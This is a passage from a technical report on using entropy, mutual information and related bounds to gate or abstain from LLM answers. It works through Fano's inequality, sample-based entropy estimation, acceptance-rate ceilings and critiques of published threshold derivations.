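This is Fano's inequality, which the information theorist Robert Fano proposed in 1952. It gives the lowest error possible at a given entropy. In *Relations Between Entropy and Error Probability*, Feder and Merhav (1994) derived the exact upper limit for any number of answers and described the distributions that reach each limit. The error is lowest when all the answers other than the top one are equally likely. For errors up to one half, it is highest when a single other answer has all the remaining probability.

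With four options, an entropy of one bit is compatible with an error anywhere from 19% to 50%. The error is 19% when one option has probability 0.81 and the others have about 0.063 each, and 50% when the probability is split evenly between two options. The table gives the range for other entropies.

| Entropy | Lowest error, 4 possible answers | Lowest error, 1,000 possible answers | Highest error |
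|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| 0.286 bits | 3.7% | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 bits | 7.4% | 3.0% | 11.0% |
| 1 bit | 19% | 6.5% | 50% |
| 1.5 bits | 35% | 10% | 59% |

A gate needs the threshold in the last column, which doesn't depend on the number of possible answers. But this threshold withholds some answers that meet the error limit. With four options and a 5% limit, the top answer always meets the limit when entropy is below 0.286 bits and always exceeds it above 0.366 bits. Between those values, it may or may not meet the limit. With 1,000 possible answers, the upper end of this range rises to 0.785 bits.

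The band is even wider for single tokens because vocabularies are large. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same expression for diffusion language models, which can fill in tokens in any order. In its example, the top token has a probability of 0.95 and the vocabulary has 50,000 entries, so the entropy can be as high as 1.07 bits, nearly four times the threshold.

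An operator who has the whole distribution should therefore skip the entropy and compare 1 − p₁ with the error limit. The bound is useful for auditing a system that stores only the entropy, or for working out what someone else's entropy threshold implies about error.

Fano's inequality can show that an answer is too uncertain, but not that it is reliable. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses it to derive a ceiling on a model's accuracy when it answers in one pass. For tasks below a certain difficulty, the ceiling is 100%, which is compatible with any accuracy, including zero, although the paper describes performance there as "perfect and stable".

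### What 0.3 and 0.7 mean on an entropy scale

The conventional grey zone means something very different when the score is an entropy. The table gives the top answer's highest possible error at each end of the zone, again assuming that the probabilities are true.

| What the score measures | Score of 0.3 | Score of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of error | 30% | 70% |
| Entropy in bits | 5% | 19% |
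| Entropy in nats | 9% | 50% |
| Entropy divided by the logarithm of ten samples | 47% | 80% |

The figures in the second row are exact for a yes-or-no question. A gate that withholds answers with a binary entropy above 0.7 bits blocks every answer with an error above 19%, including answers that are right 80% of the time. A threshold of 0.7 nats would block nothing, because the entropy of a yes-or-no question is at most 0.693 nats, reached at an even split. The HalluScan benchmark uses the scale in the last row.

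An auditor who finds a threshold of 0.3 in a configuration file should ask for the score's formula, including the base of the logarithm and anything the score is divided by, before asking whether 0.3 is strict enough.

### Estimating entropy from a few samples

The bound applies to the entropy of the answers, and token entropy cannot replace it. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a model with half a billion parameters that answered a multiple-choice question with "D" at a token entropy of 0.000 bits. Five sampled answers were D, A, B, D and C, which have an entropy of 1.922 bits. Samples drawn from the token probabilities behind the first figure would almost never differ, so the two figures must come from different sampling settings or different points in the output.

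Samples give only a rough estimate of the answer entropy. Suppose the gate has an answer and draws five more, all of which match it. The estimated entropy is then zero. But if the model had a 45% chance of giving a different answer each time, five matches in a row would still happen 5% of the time, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. At 95% confidence, five matches allow up to 45% disagreement. Ten matches allow up to 26%, and disagreement at that rate means an entropy of at least 0.83 bits, nearly three times the threshold for a 5% limit. Lowering the bound on disagreement to 5% takes 59 matches, the same number of samples needed to certify a 5% error target when none are errors.

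With few samples, the usual formula for semantic entropy also gives values that are too low on average, because the samples tend to miss the rarer meanings. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found this bias in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* when they compared estimates from ten samples with an estimate from 100, using five open models. Because of this bias, a gate with a threshold of 0.286 bits would release too many answers. Tuning the threshold on labelled answers with the same estimator avoids this problem, since the tuned threshold already accounts for the low values.

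McCabe and colleagues adapted methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. The adapted methods start by counting the meanings that appear exactly once. If ten samples split 7, 2 and 1 over three meanings, one sample in ten has a meaning that no other sample shares, so the estimated coverage is 90%. A standard correction for coverage then raises the entropy from 0.80 to 1.00 nats. McCabe and colleagues' own version, which also uses how strongly the answers entail one another, made the estimates more accurate for every model and dataset tested. On biomedical questions with Gemma 3 12B, it cut the mean squared error from 1.79 to 0.69.

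When all ten answers agree, which is the case that matters most for gating, the standard correction leaves the entropy at zero. No meaning appears exactly once, so the estimated coverage is 100%.

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) avoids this by treating the entropy as an unknown quantity with a mean and a variance. The method starts from a prior over the possible answer distributions and updates it with each sample. In the simplest case, with two possible answers and every split equally likely beforehand, the expected entropy after ten identical answers is 0.36 bits. It falls below 0.286 bits only after 16. These values depend on the prior, and an expected value isn't a guarantee, but the estimate is more realistic than zero. The method can also draw more samples for harder questions, stopping when the variance is small enough, although the paper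 prints the stopping rule with its inequality reversed. It needed 59% as many samples as Farquhar and colleagues' method to reach the same AUROC.

Much of that saving comes from token probabilities. The probability of a meaning is at least the total probability of any set of different texts that express it. If the model writes exactly "KRAS G12C" with probability 0.96, all other meanings together have at most 0.04, and the operator knows this after one sample. This works only for short answers, because the probability of any exact wording shrinks as the text gets longer.

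### When the model is sure and wrong

Even an exact entropy measures only how much the model's answers vary. If a model always names G12D as the target of sotorasib, the bound gives an error of zero, even though every answer is wrong.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such cases. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 further samples all had the same meaning. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The low figures are nearly guaranteed by the definition, because semantic entropy measures disagreement between samples and these errors were selected for having none.

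On self-consistent errors, token probability had an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.63, and a probe trained on the same dataset reached 0.75 to 0.86. Adding a probe on a second model, which read the first model's answer, raised this to 0.81 to 0.93. A second model helps because models seldom share these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent one.

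Entropy is an especially weak signal of error on questions about popular misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that on some datasets, nearly half of the answers were wrong when all five samples agreed.

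Reasoning reduces the number of errors but makes the remaining ones more likely to be identical. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran two sizes of Qwen3 on five benchmarks, switching reasoning on and off without changing the weights. With reasoning on, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem were identical rose in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on a set of maths problems. It also rose in all nine comparisons limited to problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. The share of problems that the model solved in fewer than half of its attempts fell from 37% to 14% on average. Fewer wrong answers therefore reach the gate, but those that do are more likely to have low entropy.

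### How much a small divergence can add

How far the bound can be off depends on how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies. Suppose the model's first choice has the same probability on every question in a group, as does its second choice, and so on. Let Q be these probabilities, and let P be how often each choice is correct. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D = Σ P ln(P/Q), measures how far apart P and Q are, in nats. By Pinsker's inequality, P and Q differ on the probability of any event by at most √(D/2).

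With a divergence of 0.02 nats, the true probability that the top choice is wrong can be up to √(0.02/2) = 0.1, or 10 percentage points, above what the model's probabilities imply. A gate set for a 5% error rate would then allow a true error rate of up to 15%.

Pinsker's inequality is nearly exact for error rates around one half, where a divergence of 0.02 nats can turn 50% into 60%, but it is too pessimistic for rare errors. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) states the sharper rule behind it, that the divergence between two distributions is at least the divergence between two coin flips whose probabilities of heads are the event's probabilities under those distributions. With a divergence of 0.02 nats, a believed error of 5% then means a true error of at most 10%. To keep the true error below 5%, the believed error must be at most 1.8%, which requires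 lowering the entropy threshold from 0.286 to 0.129 bits.

Actual divergences can be much larger. Althoubi cites a study by Ding (2026) in which GPT-4.1 answered difficult science questions 50 times each. When more than 80% of the samples agreed, the answer was wrong 48% of the time. The model's own probabilities implied an error below 20%. That gap requires a divergence of about 0.2 nats, ten times the figure above. Althoubi cautions that the study didn't record the exact model versions. Ding also found that part of the agreement came from the position of the options.

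Estimating D requires labelled answers, because it depends on how often each choice was correct. An operator who has labels can measure the error rate of the released answers directly and certify a threshold, so they don't need the entropy bound. An operator without labels has to assume something about how often each choice is correct.

### What repeated prompting can detect

*To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024), a separate paper from the group's work on conformal abstention, bounds the divergence without labels under an added assumption. The method is to ask the model a question, put its answer into the prompt as a possible answer, and ask again. The addition should make no difference if the model has learned the answer, so if the second answer tends to follow the first, the model is probably unsure.

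The assumption is that, under the true distribution, an answer doesn't depend on the answers already in the prompt. The target of sotorasib stays the same whatever somebody has suggested. For two answers y₁ and y₂, the true joint probability is therefore P(y₁)P(y₂), while the model's is Q(y₁)Q(y₂ | y₁). Let Q₁ and Q₂ be the model's overall distributions for the first and second answers, and let I be the mutual information between the two answers. The divergence of the model's pairs from the true pairs is then

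D(pairs) = I + D(Q₁‖P) + D(Q₂‖P).

None of these terms can be negative, so D(pairs) is at least I, which the operator can estimate from the model alone.

Suppose the pharmacy's model gives G12C and G12D a probability of 0.5 each and repeats whichever one is in the prompt 90% of the time. Then the mutual information I is 0.37 nats, so the model's pairs of answers diverge from the truth by at least that much. The operator has good reason to send the question to a pharmacist.

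A small I means only that the divergence is at least some small number, so the divergence could still be large. If the model answers G12D whatever the prompt contains, for example, I is zero even though all the answers are wrong. Correcting an entropy bound for model error requires an upper limit on the divergence, so a lower limit can be used to flag doubt but not to certify an answer.

*Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) adapts the method to computer programs, using three samples and prompts that include up to two answers. It treats zero mutual information as a sign that a program is probably correct. This doesn't follow from the theorem, but it may hold for a particular set of programming tasks, and one can test whether it does on labelled programs.

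The bound also applies to pairs of answers, not to the first answer alone. A model asked to predict a fair coin might say heads half of the time, which is exactly right, but still copy any result it finds in the prompt. The mutual information would then be large because the second answers are wrong.

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) suggests that trained models can tell questions with a learnable answer from questions with a random one. It describes a small model trained on invented questions, some with a fixed answer it could learn and others with an answer that changed at random each time. When the prompt included an answer, right or wrong, the model shifted its predictions towards that answer on the learnable questions but not on the random ones. Entropy can't make this distinction, because an even split between two answers has one bit of entropy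 in both cases. However, the model's training examples marked which type each question was, and real questions have no such mark.

The independence assumption fails when an earlier answer changes what counts as a good reply. If someone asks for a side effect of a drug and the prompt already contains "nausea", a sensible reply may name a different one. An answer in milligrams can also show which unit an ambiguous question was asking for. In such cases the model's output should depend on the earlier answer, so the mutual information overstates the model's epistemic uncertainty. Even when the assumption holds, the operator still has to choose how large the mutual information must be before the gate sends a question for checking.

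### The "information-theoretic optimal" threshold

*Think Just Enough* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) presents a threshold that appears to come directly from information theory. The threshold is used to decide whether a model can stop reasoning early. The model can take up to four steps on a problem, but the system stops it after the first if the entropy is low enough.

The system scores the first step by the average entropy of its tokens, not by the entropy of the answers. For each token, it takes the 20 most likely candidates, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and computes the entropy. A long solution contains many predictable tokens and many harmless wording choices, so the 0.286-bit threshold has no meaning on this scale. For one of the models, GPT OSS 20B, even correct solutions to a set of competition problems averaged 0.72 bits.

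Their "information-theoretic optimal" threshold is

τ = μ_c + σ_c ln(1 + |d|),

where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of the score on correct answers, and d is the difference between the means for wrong and correct answers in units of their pooled standard deviation. All of these quantities come from labelled answers. Sharma and Chopra say that the formula follows from maximising the mutual information between entropy and correctness, but their appendix only states it and lists some convenient properties.

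A simple case shows that this doesn't follow. Suppose correct and wrong answers are equally common, and their scores are normally distributed with equal standard deviations and means four standard deviations apart. The most informative threshold is then halfway between the means, two standard deviations above the mean for correct answers, but the formula gives 1.61 standard deviations.

The paper's "Bayesian optimal" threshold is correctly derived as the score at which the bell curves for correct and wrong answers cross. But it minimises errors only if correct and wrong answers are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The table applies several rules to the published figures for Qwen3 30B on 30 competition problems, of which it solved 70% in the first step. The last two rows add the factors that the paper's rule leaves out.

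| Rule | Threshold (bits) |
|---|---|
| Mean of correct answers | 0.244 |
| "Scale-invariant universal" formula | 0.317 |
| "Information-theoretic optimal" formula | 0.346 |
| "Bayesian optimal": where the curves cross | 0.346 |
| Crossing adjusted for 70% correct, equal costs | 0.388 |
| The same, with a wrong stop ten times as costly as a needless step | 0.264 |

The two "optimal" rules agree here by coincidence, but they give different values, 0.70 and 0.61, for GPT OSS 120B on graduate-level science questions. When 70% of answers are correct, stopping at the crossing is best only if a wrong stop is 2.33 times as bad as continuing needlessly, a judgement that is never stated in the paper.

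The main results set the threshold at the mean score of correct answers rather than using any of these derivations. By design, this threshold stops on roughly half of the correct answers. Sharma and Chopra suggest that five to ten labelled examples are enough to set it. With five correct answers and Qwen's spread of scores, the estimated mean has a standard error of 0.042 bits. A threshold within one standard error of the true mean could stop on anywhere from a third to two thirds of the correct answers.

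The paper reports that this rule saves 25–50% of tokens without any loss of accuracy. For Qwen on the same 30 problems, the figures are consistent with a gate that stopped on 13 problems and was correct on all of them. With only 13 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. According to the paper, this accuracy is also for the answers after all four steps, which isn't the same as the accuracy of stopping after the first. The paper gives the token saving for this model and rule as 43% in one table and 24% in another.

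Sharma and Chopra found no threshold that worked across models and datasets. For Llama 3.3 70B, which had less training in reasoning, scores averaged 0.242 bits on correct answers and 0.255 bits on wrong ones, too close for any threshold to separate them. In this report's terms, all four of their thresholds are tuned, and each new pairing of model and dataset needs its own labelled answers.

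## Working out how much information a gate needs

An operator can use mutual information to show that no threshold on a given score will meet an error target, but not to choose the threshold. Suppose a fifth of a model's answers are wrong and the operator wants at most 2% errors among the released ones. The score must then carry a minimum amount of information about which answers are wrong, and that minimum rises with the share of answers the operator wants to release.

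### A ceiling on the acceptance rate

Let e be the share of answers that are wrong before gating, q the acceptance rate, r the error rate among released answers and s the error rate among the rest. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coin flips that come up "wrong" with probabilities r and e is

d(r‖e) = r ln(r/e) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − e)).

The mutual information between the gate's decision and the correctness of the answer is the average of this divergence over the two groups:

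q d(r‖e) + (1 − q) d(s‖e).

The gate computes its decision from the score alone. By the data-processing inequality, nothing computed from the score can carry more information about correctness than the score does. If the score carries I nats, the sum above is therefore at most I. Neither term can be negative, so the first term alone is also at most I, which gives

q ≤ I / d(r‖e).

If the released answers err less often than r allows, the divergence is larger and the ceiling still holds. With e = 0.2 and r = 0.02, the divergence is 0.153 nats, so a score that carries 0.1 nats allows an acceptance rate of at most 65%.

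The withheld group lowers this ceiling further, because it must contain every error the gate didn't release. Its error rate is s = (e − qr)/(1 − q). At an acceptance rate of 45%, about 35% of the withheld answers are wrong. The released group then uses 0.069 nats and the withheld group 0.032 nats. The total is just over 0.1 nats, so the full ceiling is about 45%. The table gives both ceilings for the same error rates.

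| Information in the score | Simple ceiling | Full ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 6.5% | 6.3% |
| 0.05 nats | 33% | 27% |
| 0.1 nats | 65% | 45% |
| 0.2 nats | no limit | 66% |
| 0.42 nats or more | no limit | 82% |

The last row is Kotte's limit for a perfect score, which *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) recommends checking before choosing a score.

To estimate I, an operator can sort labelled answers into groups by score, compute the divergence between each group's error rate and the overall error rate, and average the results, weighted by group size. Small groups make the estimate too high. If each of the ten answers in the earlier example had its own group, the score would appear to determine correctness completely. When the score carries no information about correctness, the estimate is too high by about (k − 1)/(2N) nats with k groups and N answers, or 0.009 nats with 10 groups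 and 500 answers. The ceiling calculated from this estimate applies only to thresholds at the edges of the groups.

An operator with labelled answers can also try thresholds directly, but the ceiling covers every rule based on the same score, including rules that use several thresholds or recalibrate the score. If the target lies above the ceiling, the operator needs a different score or a better model.

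Cacioli's figures for Gemma 2 9B show how much this can vary by subject. If a fifth of the answers were wrong in both subjects, average token log-probability would carry 0.040 nats on science and technology questions and 0.138 nats on popular culture. With a 2% target, a gate could release at most 22% of the science answers and 54% of the popular culture answers.

### Why a gate may fall far below the ceiling

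Karim and colleagues call Fano's inequality a necessary condition, and the ceiling is one too. A score can carry a lot of information and still be useless for a particular target. Suppose a score flags a tenth of all answers, every flagged answer is wrong, and all the other answers get the same score. This score carries 0.19 nats, and the full ceiling for a 2% target is then 64%. But 11% of the unflagged answers are wrong, so a gate with that target can't release any of them.

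Alves and Vermeersch's results show the same gap in practice. The argument also works with their measure of resolution in place of mutual information, which gives q/(1 − q) ≤ resolution/(e − r)². With a 5% error target, the ceiling on q is 38% for their model's stated confidence and 60% for the same model as judge. Stated confidence could release nothing, and the judge released 0.5%.

Mutual information also limits ranking quality. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that AUROC can differ from 0.5 by at most √(I/(2p(1 − p))), where p here is the model's overall accuracy. At 80% accuracy, a score with 0.01 nats of mutual information has an AUROC of at most 0.68. With 0.1 nats, the formula allows any AUROC, so the bound is useful only for weak scores. The same paper shows that entropy can become a weak score when a correct and an incorrect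 response differ in only one key word.

For two-class classifiers, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) shows that the accuracy lost relative to a perfect gate is at most the sum of three errors. The first comes from randomness in the correct labels, the second from the model's inaccurate estimates of the label probabilities, and the third from ranking accepted cases in the wrong order. Gating the same model with a better score mainly reduces the ranking error.

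### The information-lift certificate

A score based on information can look as though it comes with a guarantee. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics*, propose a certificate that compares the model's probabilities with those of a "skeleton", a simpler baseline such as a table of word frequencies. The lift of a token is

ln P(token | question) − ln S(token),

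where P is the model's probability and S the baseline's. If the model gives "BRCA1" a probability of 0.10 and the baseline gives it 0.01, the lift is 2.3. A word like "the" has a lift near zero. The method sets negative lifts to zero, caps large ones at 12 and combines them into an "information budget" for the whole answer. In one of the paper's examples, the threshold is 4.5. A correct answer about the gene BRCA1 has a budget of 5.2 and gets through, while a false one has 2.8 and doesn't.

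Across eight datasets, the method released an average of 77.0% of answers at a 2% error target, compared with 67.0% for the best competing method. The models tested are now several generations old.

The main theorem is a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits an average over a family of baselines and adds a penalty for how far the final choice of baseline departs from the one made before seeing the data. For a single fixed baseline, it states that with probability 1 − δ,

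Δ ≤ Δ̂ + √(2v ln(1/δ)/n) + c ln(1/δ)/n.

Here Δ is the true average lift, Δ̂ is the average over n calibration samples, and v and c describe how widely the lifts vary. The bound doesn't depend on whether the outputs are correct, so it would stay the same if a grader swapped every "correct" and "wrong" label.

The printed formula for the threshold has the same flaw. It uses only the lifts, subtracting the margin from their average, Δ̂. The target error rate is listed as an input to the algorithm but isn't used in any step, so targets of 2% and 20% give the same threshold. The margin also moves the threshold in the wrong direction, making the gate more permissive when there is less evidence. With the published values of v and c for GPT-4 on one dataset, the threshold is 0.17 below the average lift with 500 calibration samples and 1.2 below it with 10. When the lifts fail a statistical test,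 the paper enlarges v and c as a precaution, but in this formula that lowers the threshold further.

In their appendix, Akter and colleagues tell the operator to "invert" the bound to find the threshold that guarantees the target, but the bound contains no error rate to solve for. They also recommend checking the threshold on held-out data, and in their experiments they chose thresholds that gave about 2% errors on validation data. Because the thresholds were tuned this way, the 77% isn't a certified result, though it may well be a fair measurement of how the gate performed.

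On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, the method released 82.1% of answers, and 1.8% of those were wrong. At that rate, a calibration set of 500 questions would yield about 410 released answers. To certify a 2% error target at 95% confidence, even for a single threshold, at most three of them could be wrong. A true error rate of 1.8% would produce about seven errors on average, so a calibration set of this size would probably fail to certify the target.

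The paper also gives a ceiling on the acceptance rate, √κ/(1 − 2h), where κ is the information in nats and h is the target error rate. This formula leaves out the base error rate, and a gate can exceed the ceiling. For κ = 0.1 and h = 0.02, the ceiling is 33%. Suppose a score splits the answers into two groups, one with 44% of the answers, of which 2% are wrong, and one with the other 56%, of which 34% are wrong. A fifth of all answers are wrong and the score carries 0.098 nats, but the gate can release the entire 44%. A simpler counterexample is a model that is wrong 1% of the time. With a 2% target, its operator can release every answer using a score that carries no information, for which the formula gives a ceiling of zero.

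The proof goes wrong where it assumes that the divergence between the scores of correct and wrong answers is at most twice the mutual information. For a perfect score that divergence is infinite, while the mutual information is at most 0.69 nats. The paper does restrict the theorem to a "binary composite hypothesis setting", but this doesn't fix the base rate. The formula is valid if half of the model's answers are wrong. A corrected version that works for any base rate above the target is

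q ≤ √(I e(1 − e)/2) / (e − r),

which gives 50% in the example.

The reported results also contradict the original formula. If a gate releases 82.1% of answers and at most 2% of those are wrong, then at most 19.5% of all answers can be wrong. Even a score that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would then carry at most 0.494 nats of information about correctness, and the formula would limit acceptance to 73%, below the reported 82.1%.

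The paper's explanation of its best-known result is also flawed. On 100 harmful medical errors, the method blocked 96%, compared with 18–31% for methods based on entropy or agreement between samples. Akter and colleagues suggest that dangerous claims have low lift because the baseline gives them a low probability, but a low baseline probability raises the lift, since the formula subtracts its logarithm. The comparison also favours the new method, because it included only errors to which the model gave a probability above 0.7, the kind that confidence scores miss.

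The familiar cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7 appear in the rules for choosing a baseline. The operator should use a smoothed version of the model's own probabilities if the ratio of distinct words to total words is above 0.7, and a model of word frequencies in the domain if it is below 0.3. The paper supports these rules with a correlation of 0.82 between this ratio and the best smoothing setting across eight datasets, but a correlation can't determine where either cut-off should be. A separate setting, which balances two goals when the method learns a baseline, also has a recommended range of 0.3 to 0.7. The published test of that setting includes 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 but not 0.7. Acceptance and errors were both slightly higher at 1.0 than at 0.3.

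A later method, *CGRiC*, splits an answer into claims that depend on one another and uses information lift to give each claim its own risk bound. Anyone auditing such a system should check where the calculation uses graded errors.

### A signal with too little information

*Brief Is Better* (Qi, 2026) gives an example of an uninformative score in function calling, where a model chooses a software function and fills in its arguments. The study gave a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters 200 such tasks, each with two to four candidate functions. The model completed 44% of them correctly when it answered immediately, 64% after 32 tokens of reasoning and 25% after 256 tokens.

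Compared with answering at once, 32 tokens of reasoning corrected 60 answers, spoiled 20 and made no difference to the other 120. A perfect gate would switch reasoning off for only those 20 tasks and reach 74% accuracy. Qi tried to approximate this gate by allowing reasoning only when the entropy of the model's initial choice between functions was below a threshold. The best threshold gave 64.0%, the same as always reasoning, even though Qi chose and tested it on the same tasks.

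Average entropy was 0.51 nats on tasks where reasoning helped and 0.63 on tasks where it hurt, with standard deviations of about 0.4 (p = 0.092). If both sets of entropies were roughly normally distributed, entropy would give only about 0.01 nats of information about whether reasoning would help or hurt, compared with the 0.56 nats a perfect gate needs.

The ceiling explains why such a weak signal gained nothing. Reasoning hurt performance on a quarter of the 80 tasks where it made a difference. Switching it off for a group of these tasks helps only if reasoning hurts performance on more than half of the group. The divergence between shares of 0.5 and 0.25 is 0.144 nats, so a signal with 0.01 nats can pick out such a group from at most about 7% of the 80 tasks, which is five or six tasks. Even with a group that large, the gate would barely break even.

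Qi explains that this entropy measures doubt about which function to call, while reasoning also helps with the arguments. After 32 tokens of reasoning, the model chose the wrong candidate function in 1.5% of tasks but got the arguments wrong in 32%. Changing the fixed rule to 16 tokens of reasoning on every task raised accuracy to 71.5%, a better result than adding a gate.

### How many examples it takes to learn when to abstain

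The function-calling gate had a poor signal. A system that learns from examples also needs data to find out which questions it can answer. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) works out how much, using the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, under which a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Abstaining scores 1 point less than a correct answer, and a wrong answer scores K = 1/(1 − t) points less, which is 4 points at t = 0.75 and 10 at t = 0.9.

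In Jiang's setting, every question has one of two answers. The learner is given n questions with correct answers and a class of rules, one of which generates all the answers. For t of at least 0.5, the best learner's expected score falls short of perfect by roughly π/n in the worst case, so reducing the shortfall to ε takes roughly π/ε examples. Here π measures how much the class leaves undetermined. It is at least half the number of questions whose answers the rules leave completely free, and at most the number that could each be the single exception to a rule, with both counts capped at n + 1. The theorem's upper and lower limits differ by a factor of about 43, so an operator can't use it to plan a labelling budget.

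With two possible answers, abstaining gives no gain up to t = 0.5. A learner with no information can guess at random and be wrong half the time, losing K/2 points on average. When t is at most 0.5, K is at most 2, so guessing loses no more than the one point lost by abstaining. With m equally likely answers, guessing is as good as abstaining only up to t = 1/m, which is 0.25 for four options and close to zero for an open question such as a drug's molecular target.

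At thresholds above 0.5, the gain depends on the class of problems. It is largest, K/2, when the answers are unrelated, as in a list of separate facts. In that case the gain is exactly 1 (no improvement), 2 and 5 at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, whatever the number of examples. Suppose the pharmacy's system must learn 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no facts, and users ask about each equally often. If it abstains on every question it hasn't seen, its shortfall equals the chance that the next question is new. It needs about 3,000 examples to reduce this to 0.05 at any threshold of 0.5 or higher. A system that has to guess at new questions needs about 4,600 examples to reach the same shortfall at t = 0.9.

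The gain is much smaller if a default answer is right for all but a few scattered questions. A learner that gives the default answer to unfamiliar questions will rarely be wrong, so abstaining helps little. With enough questions and examples, the gain stays below 2 however large the penalty for mistakes. The gain falls between these extremes when the answer matches one of many yes-or-no features and the learner has to find out which. It then grows only with the logarithm of K, again given enough examples.

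Abstention can therefore be much more useful in one application than in another, even if both have the same penalty for mistakes. Jiang's results assume that t is given, so the operator still has to derive it from the penalties. They also assume that no examples are mislabeled.

### Errors from limited memory

A model may get a fact wrong even when the fact was in its training data, because it stores a vast number of facts in a limited number of parameters. Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory gives the smallest memory that can keep errors below a chosen level. Two studies from 2026 apply it to hallucination.

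Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, consider a model that scores plausible claims, only a tiny share of which are facts it has learned. The facts follow no pattern, so the model can't infer one from another. Guo and Li prove that if training penalises errors with the usual logarithmic loss, the best use of limited memory is to give every fact the same high score, even though some false claims then get that score too. The other false claims get a score of zero. With b bits of memory per fact, the share of false claims that get the same score as the facts is 2⁻ᵇ, or 3.1% for 5 bits.

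No threshold can remove these errors without rejecting everything, because any threshold low enough to accept the facts also accepts this 3.1% of false claims. How much harm the errors do depends on what users ask. About 3% of accepted claims are wrong if half of all claims are true, but 76% are wrong if only one claim in a hundred is true.

A second theorem covers any rule that accepts or rejects claims, however it computes the score. If the rule rejects a share a of the facts and accepts a share b of the false claims, the model needs at least d(1 − a‖b) bits of memory per fact. With 5 bits per fact, a system that may reject 10% of the facts could accept as few as 1.5% of the false claims. An operator can't reach 1.5% by adjusting the threshold on the scores described above. Rejecting a random tenth of the high-scoring claims would lower the share of false claims accepted only from 3.1%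 to 2.8%. Accepting no false claims would take unlimited memory, unless the system also rejected every fact.

The experiments broadly agree with the theory. Guo and Li trained small models to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters, and some of the other strings scored as high as the learned ones. The scores were spread out instead of taking two exact values, so changing the threshold on a real model can still trade some errors for others. Their fine-tuned two-billion-parameter model stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter, compared with about 2 bits in the small models. An operator therefore can't work out the available memory from a model's size, and without knowing the available memory, they can't use the theorems to calculate a particular gate's error rate.

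Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, prove a lower limit on overall error using the same data-processing inequality as the acceptance ceiling. Their model has seen M of N questions, each with K equally likely answers, and has B bits of memory. Its error rate is at least

(M/N) δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N)(1 − 1/K),

where δ(B/M) is the lowest possible error on the facts it has seen, given B/M bits for each. The second term comes from guessing at the facts it hasn't seen. With ten possible answers, storing a fact exactly takes 3.32 bits, so 160 bits hold 48 facts.

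They confirmed the general pattern by teaching language models made-up facts. The models made more errors on these facts as the number of facts grew, and adding trainable parameters delayed the increase. The paper mentions abstention only as a way to avoid questions outside a model's reliable knowledge, and it derives no threshold.

A limit on overall error can't determine how much information a gate needs, because two models with similar error rates can need very different gates. For example, two models might each have 160 bits of memory for 5,000 questions. The first spreads its memory over 500 facts and gets at least 65% of those wrong, and its overall error is at least 87.5%. The second stores 48 facts exactly and guesses at the rest, for an overall error of 89.1%. If the first model's errors are spread evenly over the facts it has seen, a gate with a 5% error target can release none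 of its answers. A gate on the second model can release all 48 stored facts without a mistake if its score distinguishes them from the guesses.
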